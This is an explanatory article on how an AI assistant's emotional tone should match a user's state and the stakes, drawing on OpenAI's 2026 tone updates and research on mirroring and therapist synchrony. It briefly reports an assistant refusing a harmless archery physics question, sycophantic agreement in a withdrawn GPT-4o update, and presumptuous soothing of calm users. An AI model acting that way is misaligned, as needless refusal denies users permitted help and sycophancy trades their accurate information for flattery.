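# Matching an AI assistant's emotional tone to the user's state and the stakes

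## What emotional register is and how assistants get it wrong

Emotional register is how intense, warm and fast a reply is, as distinct from what it asserts or advises. Companies that build AI assistants adjust it often, usually after users complain. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's most-used model, GPT-5.2 Instant, with GPT-5.3 Instant, and gave tone as one of its main reasons. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it admitted that the older model could come across as overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about what users wanted or felt. It promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

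The announcement includes both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". It then cited the ratio of men to women, the long working hours and the number of people who plan to leave, added that none of this made the user unlovable, and closed by asking whether the user was really "surrounded by people who aren't wired for the kind of love you want". GPT-5.3 Instant began by saying that a lot of people struggle with dating in the city, including smart and attractive ones, and that usually nothing is wrong with them. It followed with an explanation under nine headings. OpenAI commented that the new model goes straight to the answer and skips an unhelpful reassurance.

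That is only partly true. The new opening still reassures, though it talks about people in general. Further down, one heading suggests that the user might not be the problem, and the closing lines rule out personal failure. The main change is that GPT-5.3 Instant no longer starts by answering a fear the user hadn't voiced. The question was eight words long and could have come from someone who was lonely, curious or joking. The new answer mentions the user's coming move to New York, so the model apparently had access to earlier chats, but neither answer points to any sign of distress in them. The two answers also give somewhat different reasons for the user's trouble, so comparing them is a poor test of tone alone.

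Users had been blunter than OpenAI. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, people on Reddit said the chatbot made them feel "infantilized" because it treated them as panicking when they only wanted information. Some canceled their subscriptions. One said that nobody has ever calmed down because they were told to. The stock phrases had become memes by then, as Hall noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'*. OpenAI accepted that the fault was real, but it is hard to tell how common it was, because the company's announcement gives no figure for how often the phrases occurred and people who post complaints are not a representative sample of users.

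### The dimensions of register

Linguists use "register" broadly to mean any variety of language that suits an occasion. Emotional register is one part of this, and it has four dimensions that matter for an assistant.

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Arousal is how activated a person or a piece of language is, from calm to frantic. An assistant learns little from either one alone. Grief and panic are both unpleasant, but a grieving person may write slowly and say almost nothing, while a panicking person may send six messages in a minute. Panic and elation are both high in arousal but call for very different replies.

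Warmth is the degree to which wording signals care and good intent toward the user. It varies separately from arousal. A night nurse can be warm and calm, for example, while a tabloid headline can be agitated without being warm. Pace is how fast and how densely a reply delivers its content. In speech it depends on tempo and pauses, and in text on sentence length and how many points the reader has to take in at once.

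Here is one sentence in three registers:

- "The payment failed because your card expired in May; enter a new card by Friday to keep the account open."
- "Sorry, this is an annoying thing to find in your inbox: the payment failed because your card expired in May, and if you enter a new card by Friday you'll keep the account open."
- "Oh no, the payment failed!! Your card expired in May, so enter a new card by Friday, quick, to keep the account open!"

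The first version is cool and level, the second warm and unhurried, and the third agitated, but all three give the same cause, deadline and remedy. A rough test of whether only the register has changed is to list everything each version claims or advises and compare the lists. Opening the second version with "this is easy to fix" would sound warm, but it would add a claim, and that claim would be false for a customer whose bank has just frozen their accounts. "You're not broken" also fails the test, because it makes a claim about the user that could be wrong.

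### Validation, endorsement and stakes

Much of the trouble with warm replies comes from confusing validation with endorsement, which feel alike to the user. Validation means saying that a feeling is understandable, while endorsement means agreeing with the user's account of what caused events or who is to blame.

If a user writes, "My manager left me off the email thread to humiliate me," a validating reply might be, "It makes sense that this hurt," which holds whether the manager acted out of spite or mistyped an address. "She wanted to humiliate you" is endorsement, and the assistant has no grounds for it because it has heard only one side of a story about another person's motives. Many common phrases mix validation with endorsement. For example, "You have every right to be furious" sounds like a comment on the feeling, but it implies that somebody did something wrong. GPT-5.2 Instant's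 closing question about San Francisco also leans toward endorsement, since it offers the user an explanation in which other people are at fault.

A model that endorses too readily is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Sycophancy doesn't depend on tone, so a reply can be sycophantic without being warm, or tell the user very warmly that they are mistaken.

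An assistant also has to distinguish the user's state from the stakes, which are how much harm or loss could result, regardless of how the user feels. Someone might calmly mention, between two questions about dinner, that they have been taking double the packet dose of acetaminophen all week. That person needs medical advice today. Someone else might type in capitals because a spreadsheet has lost its column colors an hour before a meeting. An assistant that responds only to emotion will chat pleasantly with the first person and treat the second person's problem as an emergency.

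Models misjudge stakes even when the user shows no emotion. In another example from the March announcement, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant led with what it would not do, on the grounds that such calculations can make a weapon more effective. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about draw weight and arrow mass and started on the physics. OpenAI presents this as a fix to needless refusals, but the earlier response also got the register wrong, because it met a physics question with a guarded lecture.

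### The main errors

Overshoot is a reply more intense than what the user expressed. For example, a user mentions that a meeting went badly, and the assistant calls it devastating. The user then has to correct the assistant or wonder whether things are worse than they thought. Undershoot is a reply less intense than what the user expressed, as when a user writes that their dog died this morning and the assistant responds with a numbered list of cremation options. The list may be accurate, but it may not be useful until later.

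Overshooting and undershooting describe the direction and size of the gap between the emotional tone of the reply and that of the user. Whether a gap is a mistake depends on how it affects the person. A paramedic who stays calm while a patient screams is undershooting on purpose, and few people would want the paramedic to act otherwise.

A reply can also match the user's intensity but get the valence wrong. Someone who writes "The divorce papers are finally signed" may be relieved or heartbroken, so congratulations and condolences are both risky. Small decorations can cause the same mismatch. The March announcement includes a poem by GPT-5.3 Instant about a Philadelphia mailman's last round, which OpenAI praises for its control. The poem ends with a door quietly shutting, and a mailbox emoji follows the last word.

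Another mistake is soothing someone who is not upset, which GPT-5.2 Instant became notorious for. "Take a breath" fails because it presupposes that the user is agitated. A calm user has to read past it to reach the answer, and sounds agitated if they object. The wording is usually gentle and low in arousal, so making it less intense doesn't help, though the fault is easy to mistake for overshoot. Making it less warm doesn't help either, because a brisk "calm down" is based on the same misreading.

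Some of this may be a side effect of training models to recognize people who really are in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts on recognizing distress and responding with care. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. A model with that training could plausibly respond the same way when nobody is distressed. This is a guess, as OpenAI did not explain in the March announcement where GPT-5.2's phrasing came from.

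Such a side effect would be hard to avoid when few users are in distress, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 10,000 conversations involve someone in distress, and that a model detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will then soothe 90 people who need it and 495 who don't. About 85 percent of the people it soothes were fine, even though it classifies about 95 percent of conversations correctly. When distress is this rare, reducing false alarms helps ordinary users more than almost any change of wording, but a developer who does it carelessly will miss some of the 90 people who need soothing.

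### How developers set a model's manner

Developers can change how a model sounds in several ways. The quickest is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. A line such as "do not comment on the user's feelings unless they raise them" takes effect at once and does not change the model itself.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen example replies, after which the model tends to write like the examples without being instructed to. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If raters like being comforted, the model will learn to comfort users even when they only asked about a train timetable. Both methods change the model's internal numbers, so training aimed at tone can also change other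 behavior.

The scores may come from people or from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against a written rubric. A rubric for register might include the question "Does the reply assume an emotion that the user has not expressed?" An LLM judge can grade thousands of replies in the time a person needs for a few, but because it is the same sort of system as the model being tested, it may not flag a misplaced phrase such as "take a breath".

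Users have some say too. ChatGPT's settings let them turn its warmth and enthusiasm up or down.

### Tone fixes before and after March 2026

GPT-5.3 Instant was neither the first attempt at this problem nor the last. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, the company's running changelog, include these changes to the manner of its everyday models in 2026:

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | New system prompt, to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context |
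| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded tone |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better tone in follow-ups, fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Tighter answers, fewer needless follow-up questions and gratuitous emojis |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in conversation, better paced in practical help |
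| June 24 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More restraint, and more flexibility when users push back |
| July 6 | GPT-5.5 Instant Mini | Better calibrated tone than the previous fallback model |

The entries are short and include no measurements of tone, so they show what OpenAI thought was wrong but little about whether each fix worked. By May, OpenAI's concern had shifted from presumptuous comfort to pace, and it was trimming replies that were too long or relied too heavily on bullet points. It promoted the June revision as making the model "much more fun to talk to", as quoted by Hall in *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here*. Axios remarked in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that even subtle changes of tone can set off a backlash, which may be why the adjustments come so often. OpenAI also listed tone among GPT-5.3 Instant's remaining limitations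 and acknowledged that replies in Japanese and Korean could sound stilted.

These releases provide almost no evidence about how tone affects accuracy, because OpenAI changed both together. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model produced 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims (false statements that a model makes up) than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in fields such as medicine and law, and also promised shorter replies that kept their warmth.

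The latest correction concerns the use of users' names, which adds a little warmth. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name, and OpenAI instructed the model to do it less. On November 24, *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (Europa Press, 2026) reported a new version of the GPT-6.2 Sol model for everyday conversation. Around then, users noticed that ChatGPT had stopped using their names. It didn't use one user's name in six conversations, although it had the name, and it called another user generic pet names instead of a nickname saved in its memory. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel wrote, "We, admittedly, overcorrected," according to Keverenge's *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (2026), published on December 8 as the company rolled out a fix.

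According to Bleuel, OpenAI had asked ChatGPT to use names "less often", without specifying how much less. ChatGPT told some users it had been instructed to avoid names unless asked. A chatbot's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but a flat rule like that would produce what users saw. Developers may be tempted to ban "take a breath" in the same way. The ban would be easy to add, but it would also apply when a user is hyperventilating and might welcome the phrase.

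## How mirrored emotion can raise distress

It is natural to match the intensity of someone who really is hyperventilating. When one friend is furious about a landlord, the other often gets furious too. Psychologists call this mirroring, which means replying with the same emotion at about the same intensity. Mirroring can show that the listener has understood, but it can also keep the emotion going, because the first speaker then reacts to the reply.

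Suppose a user tells an assistant, in a rush of short messages, that they have just emailed a spreadsheet of salaries to the whole company. The assistant replies that this is a nightmare. The user had hoped the mistake was less serious than that, and the reply makes their next message more frantic. If the assistant matches that message too, the exchange can keep getting more intense, even though the assistant is never more intense than the user. Agitated wording is enough to cause this, whether or not the assistant feels anything.

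### A model of two speakers

A small model shows when such a loop grows and when it dies down. The numbers below are invented and not fitted to any data. Arousal starts at 0 for complete calm, and each turn follows two rules:

- next user arousal = a × current user arousal + b × reply arousal
- reply arousal = g × current user arousal

Here a is the share of the user's agitation that would last until the next turn anyway, and b is how strongly the reply affects the user. The assistant controls only g, the intensity of its reply relative to the user's message. A g of 1 is exact mirroring, anything higher is overshoot, and 0 is a completely flat reply. Putting the second rule into the first gives:

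next user arousal = (a + b × g) × current user arousal

Arousal grows when the part in brackets is more than 1, which happens when g is greater than (1 − a) / b. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. From a starting arousal of 5, the next five turns go like this:

| Reply | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring (g = 1) | 5 | 5.50 | 6.05 | 6.66 | 7.32 | 8.05 |
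| Half strength (g = 0.5) | 5 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 3.65 | 3.28 | 2.95 |
| Flat (g = 0) | 5 | 3.50 | 2.45 | 1.72 | 1.20 | 0.84 |

With exact mirroring, arousal rises by 10 percent a turn, so this user can get worse even if the assistant doesn't overshoot. If the user calms down faster on their own, with a = 0.5, the threshold rises to 1.25 and exact mirroring no longer raises arousal. Exact mirroring escalates arousal only if a and b add up to more than 1, so the case against it depends on how often real people meet that condition.

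The model has no ceiling and no resting level other than zero. It does not distinguish valence, so elation and panic behave identically. It also leaves out events outside the conversation and the content of the reply, although instructions for recalling the email might calm the user more than any change of tone.

The most serious omission is the distress that a flat reply can itself cause. In the table, the flatter the reply, the better the result, but a grieving person who gets a brisk, practical answer may well feel worse. One way to include this is to add a penalty of 0.3 × (1 − g)² × current user arousal. Squaring the gap keeps the penalty small unless the reply is much flatter than the user's tone. With this penalty, a flat reply keeps the user's arousal at 5, mirroring still adds 10 percent a turn, and a half-strength reply lowers arousal by 2.5 percent a turn. The best value of g is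 about a third. If the coefficient is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the best value is 0.6, but arousal still rises slightly, so no choice of intensity would calm this user.

### Published models of couples and therapists

Psychologists have built more serious versions of this model, and the best known came out of research on marriage. *Mathematics of marital conflict*, by Cook, Tyson and colleagues, gives each spouse a set point, which is the mood they would settle into without the other's influence. It also gives each spouse an emotional inertia, which corresponds to a, and an influence function, which replaces b. Researchers using this approach score each spouse's emotion in six-second windows and let one window's score affect the next.

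Each spouse has a mood of their own, whereas the assistant in the small model only multiplies the user's emotion. The influence function can also be nonlinear, so that a mild complaint has almost no effect and a contemptuous one has a large effect. A couple can then have two resting points, one friendly and one hostile, and how a conversation begins may determine which one it reaches. The scores measure valence but not arousal. The equations were also meant to generate theory about why the balance of positive and negative emotion in a couple's conversation had predicted divorce.

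In *Coregulation of therapist and client emotion during psychotherapy*, Soma, Baucom and colleagues (2020) define coregulation as a two-way emotional link that promotes stability, the opposite of the runaway loop in the table. They analyzed 227 recordings of motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking, and measured arousal by average vocal pitch.

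As clients became more volatile over a session, therapists became less so. In the small model, g fell when the client most needed it to. But when a therapist's own arousal changed more, the client's arousal tended to rise more slowly. A single fixed g cannot describe these responses. Pitch is also a rough measure, since a voice can rise with amusement as well as fear.

### Couples who answer anger with anger

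The classic evidence linking matched emotion to trouble comes from Levenson and Gottman's 1983 study of 30 married couples. Each couple talked for 15 minutes about their day and 15 about a disagreement, while sensors recorded heart rate, skin conductance, pulse and movement. Afterwards each spouse watched a video of the conversations and turned a dial to show how pleasant or unpleasant they had felt from moment to moment.

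Unhappy couples showed more negative-affect reciprocity, meaning that one spouse's unpleasant emotion made the other's more likely to follow. Their physiological responses were also more closely linked during the argument. This linkage accounted for about 60 percent of the differences in marital satisfaction between couples, which is unusually high for a psychological measure. Because the study included only 30 couples, the figure would probably be lower in a new sample.

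*Physiological Linkage During Shared Positive and Shared Negative Emotion* (Chen, Brown and colleagues, 2021), which Levenson co-wrote, lists later studies that found the same pattern, others that found the opposite and others that found neither. In the paper's own data, from 156 couples discussing a conflict, linkage averaged over the whole conversation had no relation to satisfaction.

Second by second, linkage was highest when both spouses were showing positive emotion, often because they were joking. Couples whose bodies were more in step at those moments were happier with their marriages, both then and five to six years later. This effect became much smaller once the researchers accounted for shared movement, probably from laughter. During shared unpleasant emotion, there were signs that the spouses' bodily responses moved in opposite directions, perhaps because one was attacking while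 the other defended. So matching isn't harmful in itself, and a single figure for a whole conversation can combine moments of shared laughter with moments of conflict.

Staying flat has its own risks in a marriage. *The Research*, on The Gottman Relationship Blog, describes a three-year follow-up of 30 couples in which satisfaction fell most where husbands had not reciprocated their wives' negative emotion. A husband who looks calm to an observer may seem indifferent to his wife. However, men's failure to de-escalate their partner's negative emotion did not predict how relationships stood two and a half years later in *Generalizability of Gottman and colleagues’ affective process models of couples’ relationship outcomes*, a study of 85 couples with at-risk backgrounds, recorded at about age 21.

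### Friends who go over the same problem

Friends can talk calmly and still keep each other upset through co-rumination, which means discussing problems excessively with one other person. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* lists its components as going over the same problem repeatedly, speculating about it, encouraging each other to continue and dwelling on the bad feelings. In the two-speaker model, this would raise *a*, because each turn revives agitation that might otherwise have faded. An assistant could do the same in a gentle tone by repeatedly asking the user how something felt.

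The psychologist who introduced the term "co-rumination" in 2002 gave questionnaires to 608 pupils in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more signs of depression and anxiety. Girls reported co-ruminating more than boys, which helped explain why they had closer friendships and more symptoms.

A later study, *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* (2012), followed 274 pairs of friends over six months and found evidence of emotional contagion, with depressive symptoms spreading between friends at all the ages studied. Ordinary confiding did not account for the spread, but among adolescents co-rumination, which means returning to a problem together over and over, did. Because telling a friend about a problem looked harmless, the findings don't support having an assistant steer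 users away from their feelings.

How a conversation ends may matter too. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* says that co-rumination raises anger, sadness and nervousness particularly when nobody tries to move on to a distraction or a solution. How depressed the friends already are also seems to matter. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* found that support was associated with rising symptoms in pairs of friends who were already relatively depressed, and with falling symptoms in other pairs. Its authors suggest co-rumination as the reason but did not measure it.

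The newest evidence is less alarming. *More benefits than costs* (2025) followed 510 Dutch adolescents over four waves of questionnaires. Once again, those who generally co-ruminated more were more depressed and had better friendships. But when the researchers compared each adolescent with themselves at other times, more co-rumination was not associated with more depressive symptoms, either then or later. Unhappy teenagers may seek out this kind of talk, or something else in their lives may cause both the co-rumination and the depression. The questionnaires were also months apart, so they would have missed distress that lasted only an evening.

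Results from friends talking in person may not apply to online chat. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, studied 526 adolescents at three points in time and found that, among the more socially anxious, co-ruminating with online friends weakened the link between anxiety and depressive symptoms. Battaglini, Rnic and colleagues (2024), in *Communication modality matters*, found that co-rumination in person and through digital media had different links with later depression and friendship quality.

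### Raising and lowering arousal on purpose

All of these studies were observational, so the best evidence that arousal itself affects anger comes from research that changed people's arousal. Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants in a meta-analysis of ways to manage anger. Activities that lower arousal, such as slow breathing, relaxation and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by about 0.63 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Activities that raise arousal, such as jogging, made almost no difference on average, although results varied by activity. These findings are evidence against the idea that angry people need to vent. However, they don't show that a calm listener lowers anyone's arousal, because the participants changed their own arousal through these activities, not through someone else's replies.

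In experiments that Chen and colleagues discuss, researchers put mothers through a stressful task and then reunited them with their infants. Activity in the infants' sympathetic nervous system, which drives the stress response, began to track their mothers'. The babies had not done the task themselves, so the stress presumably came from their mothers. But a baby on its mother's lap can feel her heartbeat and muscle tension, while an adult reading a screen has only the words and can decide that the writer is overreacting.

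### Synchrony between therapists and clients

Psychotherapy is a better comparison because one person is upset and the other's job is to help. Researchers there usually measure synchrony, which is how two people's signals vary together over time. The signals might be vocal pitch or skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that rises as the hands sweat.

Synchrony is easy to confuse with mirroring. If a therapist's arousal always rises a tenth as much as the client's, the two are perfectly synchronized. In the small model, every value of g above zero produces perfect synchrony, including the values that calm the user down. A high correlation therefore can't show that the therapist replied at the client's intensity.

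The result most often cited against matching comes from *Vocal Synchrony in Psychotherapy* (2014), in which Reich and colleagues examined whether matching pitch goes with rapport, as matching gestures sometimes does. They report that more pitch synchrony between therapist and client went with poorer relationships and greater distress. Altmann, Strauss and Tschacher (2022), in *Cross-Correlation- and Entropy-Based Measures of Movement Synchrony*, mention another study in which more vocal synchrony went with more symptoms of anxiety.

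Other studies have linked pitch synchrony to better sessions. One team analyzed 89 motivational interviewing sessions with people trained to play patients. Independent observers had rated each session as high or low in empathy. Higher pitch synchrony went with higher empathy ratings, but a later study failed to replicate this, according to *Associations Between Sympathetic Nervous System Synchrony, Movement Synchrony, and Speech*. *Language and Movement Synchronization in Dyadic Psychotherapeutic Interaction* (Scheidt, Pfänder and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a study by Bryan and colleagues (2018), which compared how aroused patients and clinicians sounded on average in crisis interviews. A closer match went with a stronger emotional bond. This comparison is closer to mirroring than most because it uses average levels of arousal.

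These results conflict less than they seem to, because empathy, bond and distress are different outcomes. A patient in crisis may feel very close to a clinician who sounds as worried as they are, and still leave just as frightened. A clinician's voice can also move with the client's without sounding agitated. Xiao, Bone and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling therapist empathy through prosody in drug addiction counseling*, found that therapists with high-pitched, loud voices tended to receive lower empathy ratings.

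People can also match each other's wording without matching their emotion. Language style matching compares how often two people use function words such as pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) reports a study by Borelli and colleagues in which closer matching between therapist and client predicted better attunement and less distress after treatment. It also describes an analysis by Miner and colleagues in which therapists often slowed down when patients sped up. A therapist could match a client's wording while speaking more slowly. Function words carry little emotion, so this research supports matching how a client uses them but doesn't support answering panic with panic.

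Moderate coordination may be better than either extreme. Scheidt and colleagues describe research on mothers and infants in which moderate coordination of vocal rhythm was associated with secure attachment at age one, while very high and very low coordination were both associated with insecure attachment. They report a similar pattern in adult psychotherapy. These findings fit the version of the model with a penalty for flatness, in which a partial match did best, but only loosely, because the studies measured coordination rather than intensity.

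### Whether it matters who leads

If closeness of match is a poor guide, who follows whom may matter more. A therapist might worsen a client's rising panic by following it, but the client might recover by following the therapist's calm. Two skin conductance studies tested a similar idea and got opposite results.

Prinz, Rafaeli and colleagues (2021), in *Clients’ Emotional Experiences Tied to Therapist-Led (but Not Client-Led) Physiological Synchrony*, studied imagery rescripting, a technique in which a client relives a distressing memory and then changes what happens in it. Their 50 clients, mostly women in their twenties, had severe test anxiety. Seventeen of the 22 therapists were master's students with no clinical experience. Clients reported more contentment and less anxiety and depression during the session when their arousal followed the therapist's, but more anxiety when the therapist's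 arousal followed theirs.

Tschacher, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Electrodermal synchrony of patient and therapist as a predictor of alliance*, recorded the skin conductance of 21 patients with depression or social anxiety and their six therapists. Changes in therapists' skin conductance followed changes in their patients' more than the reverse. In sessions where this pattern was stronger, therapists rated the bond as stronger and patients' distress was lower. Synchrony had no significant link with improvement over the whole course of therapy, but only 19 courses had complete data, too few for a reliable test.

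The contradiction looks less stark when the methods are side by side:

| | Prinz and colleagues | Tschacher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions analyzed | 86 | 299 |
| Treatment | Imagery rescripting | Cognitive behavioral therapy |
| Longest delay between leader and follower | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| When clients rated their distress | After the session | Before the session |
| One person's arousal rising as the other's fell | Did not count as synchrony | Counted as synchrony in the distress result |
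| Sessions in which the client led more | More anxiety | Less distress |

The timing of the ratings weakens the 2025 result considerably. Patients filled in the distress questionnaire before the session began, so a therapist who followed them well during that session can't have lowered the score. More likely, patients who arrived in a better state were easier to follow, or any benefit came from earlier sessions. Tschacher and colleagues interpret the finding as showing the value of a responsive therapist. They also suggest that a therapist who changes slowly steadies the exchange, which is hard to reconcile with a therapist whose skin conductance tracks the patient's within five seconds.

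How synchrony is measured matters just as much. The distress result appeared only with a measure that ignores direction, so a therapist who calmed down while the patient became agitated would have raised the score. A measure that separates movement in the same direction from movement in opposite directions showed no such link. The two measures shared only about 5 percent of their variance, even though they came from the same recordings.

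This problem affects the whole field. Altmann and colleagues applied several common measures of movement synchrony to the same 30 interviews. Some measures showed more synchrony when the person was more depressed and others showed less, so a researcher who chose a different formula could have published the opposite finding in good faith. They also describe an earlier comparison by Schoenherr and colleagues, which likewise concluded that the various methods do not measure the same thing.

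The imagery rescripting result also has weaknesses. The analysis involved 28 tests, covering seven moods, two kinds of synchrony and two people, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Clients rated their mood over the whole session, while the skin conductance data were meant to capture what happened during the imagery. The therapist also guides the client through the scene and often knows when the painful part is coming, so the therapist's arousal might rise first for that reason alone. A client who follows the instructions easily might both track the therapist and feel better.

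### Correlation and cause

Most of this evidence is correlational, and synchrony is especially hard to interpret because two people can react alike to the same thing. Two strangers watching the same horror film will show synchrony without influencing each other. A therapist and client discussing a car accident may do the same, since the story affects both of them. Knowing who reacted first helps only a little, because a person whose skin responds a second faster will look like the leader.

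Distress can also produce synchrony. A sobbing client's pitch varies more than a bored one's, so the therapist has more to follow and the computer has more to detect. Therapists may deliberately match a client more closely when the relationship is in trouble. Either would produce Reich's result even if matching did no harm. Settling the question requires changing the listener's behavior and measuring the effect on the speaker. The review *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* mentions simulated sessions in which therapists told to match a patient's movements seemed more empathic, but that finding concerns how the therapist came across, not how distressed the patient was.

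The loop remains plausible but unproven. People catch stress from each other, and lowering arousal reduces anger, but no study here measured b, the model's term for how much a listener's intensity adds to a speaker's. The evidence still weighs fairly heavily against assuming that a closer emotional match is better.

The case for leading is weaker. *The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, a systematic review by Lucherini Angeletti, Ventura and colleagues (2025), concludes that nonverbal synchrony is particularly associated with stronger relationships and better outcomes when the therapist leads it. But researchers don't yet agree on who normally leads. Scheidt and colleagues cite work in which patients coordinated with therapists more than therapists did with patients, while Tschacher and colleagues found the opposite.

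An assistant in a typed conversation can't lead the user by a few seconds, because it only replies. But it can keep its own level of arousal instead of multiplying the user's. In the original two-speaker model, if every reply has an arousal of 1.5 whatever the user writes, a user who starts at 5 falls to about 2.5 in five turns and eventually settles at 2. The user now follows the assistant, so the two can't keep raising each other's arousal. However, the first reply is 3.5 points below the message it answers, and to someone who has just emailed everyone's salary to the whole company, it may sound as if nobody is listening.

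## How clinicians set the intensity of a reply

Counselors, nurses and oncologists have working rules for answering frightened people without sounding panicked or indifferent. The rules come from separate traditions and partly disagree. One sentence from a patient will help to compare them: "They've moved my appointment twice, nobody will tell me what the scan showed, and I'm really scared." The patient is expressing fear, complaining about other people, and facing stakes that the listener can't yet judge.

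### Matching a feeling or slightly understating it

In 1969 Robert Carkhuff, an American psychologist who trained counselors, published a five-level scale for rating empathy. A rater compares the helper's reply with what the client has just expressed. At level 3 the two are interchangeable. Lower-level replies subtract from what the client expressed, while higher-level replies add feelings the client hasn't put into words.

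| Level | What the reply does | Possible reply to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores or badly distorts the feeling | "Which department is it?" |
| 2 | Noticeably weakens the feeling | "It's a nuisance when they keep changing the date." |
| 3 | Expresses the same feeling and meaning | "You're really scared, and after two changes you still don't know what the scan showed." |
| 4 | Adds a feeling just below the surface | "You're scared, and maybe wondering if they're putting off telling you something bad." |
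| 5 | Adds much more, and gets it right | "You're scared of the result, and with everyone else deciding when you hear it, you feel you've lost your say in your own life." |

Carkhuff treated level 3 as the minimum for a useful conversation. At that level, clients hear their own meaning reflected back, so they know the helper has understood and can go on from there. Levels 4 and 5 depend on knowing the person. A counselor in the tenth session may know what is behind the fear, but someone who has read a single sentence is guessing. If the patient hadn't suspected bad news, the level 4 reply would suggest it.

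The scale also rates feeling and meaning together, which can make it hard to tell validation from endorsement. If the patient had said "they're hiding the result from me," a reply that accepted this as fact would match the patient's meaning very well but might be false.

William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, advise counselors to slightly understate a patient's feelings when reflecting them back. If a counselor says "You're terrified," the patient may answer "Well, not terrified," and begin defending a milder version of the feeling. The patient is more likely to keep talking after "You're worried about that scan," and might say, "Worried? I haven't slept since Tuesday." Counselors sometimes overstate on purpose so that the patient will back away from a claim, a technique Miller and Rollnick call amplified reflection. When a drinker complains that his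 wife is fussing over nothing, the counselor may reply, without sarcasm, that she has no reason at all to be concerned. The drinker then often supplies a reason or two himself.

Their advice is a rule of practice and doesn't come from an experiment that varied the intensity of replies and measured how clients responded. It can also mislead, because a client who says more after an understatement may be exploring the feeling or struggling to get it heard, and the two can look much alike in a transcript. *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, by Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, cites research on doctors who told patients their symptoms were normal without engaging with the worry behind them. Some patients responded by describing more symptoms to make the doctor take notice.

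Research links therapists' empathy to better outcomes, but that can't show whether level 3 works better than a slight understatement. The physiological evidence is also thin. In *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, Voutilainen, Henttonen and colleagues (2018) coded 694 remarks by therapists in 24 sessions. Where therapists showed more empathy, clients' skin conductance was lower across the session and therapists' was higher, as if the therapists had taken on some of the emotional load. But the study included only five therapist-client pairs, and nobody assigned the therapists to be more or less empathic. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of interview styles in which patients' skin conductance rose in the empathic interviews, which the researchers in that study attributed to pleasant emotion.

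### Showing a feeling without catching it

In 1996 the psychologists György Gergely and John Watson proposed an explanation of how parents calm babies by imitating them. When a baby cries, a parent often makes a sad face but exaggerates it, slows it down or mixes it with a soothing voice. Gergely and Watson called this marking. A marked face lets the baby see its own feeling without concluding that the parent is upset too. A realistic look of fear would give a frightened baby something else to fear. Because the parent's expression closely follows the baby's state, the baby learns to connect the two, and gradually learns to recognize and control the feeling.

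They argued largely from experiments on how infants detect the effects of their own actions. Those experiments make the mechanism plausible, but they didn't compare how long babies cried when shown marked versus unmarked faces.

A nurse who made an exaggerated sad face at a patient waiting for a scan result would seem to be mocking them. With adults, clinicians can make clear whose feeling they are expressing. "That sounds frightening" attributes the fear to the patient, while "Oh God, that's frightening" expresses the speaker's own alarm. The nurse can also say "You're really scared" in a steady voice, which names a strong feeling while showing only a mild one.

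The two-speaker model used a single number, g, for the intensity of the reply. Clinical practice suggests splitting g into the intensity the speaker names, which stays close to the client's, and the intensity the speaker displays, which stays well below it. This would address much of the worry about flat replies, since a calm speaker can still show how much they have understood.

### De-escalating agitation

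In 2012 Janet Richmond and colleagues published the best-known rules for emergency department staff dealing with people who are shouting, pacing or about to hit someone. The rules were part of Project BETA, an effort by the American Association for Emergency Psychiatry to improve the treatment of agitated patients. Under the ten rules, staff keep their distance, avoid provocation, let one person do the talking, speak briefly, find out what the patient wants and feels, listen closely, agree where they can, set clear limits, offer choices and some hope, and talk the episode over afterwards.

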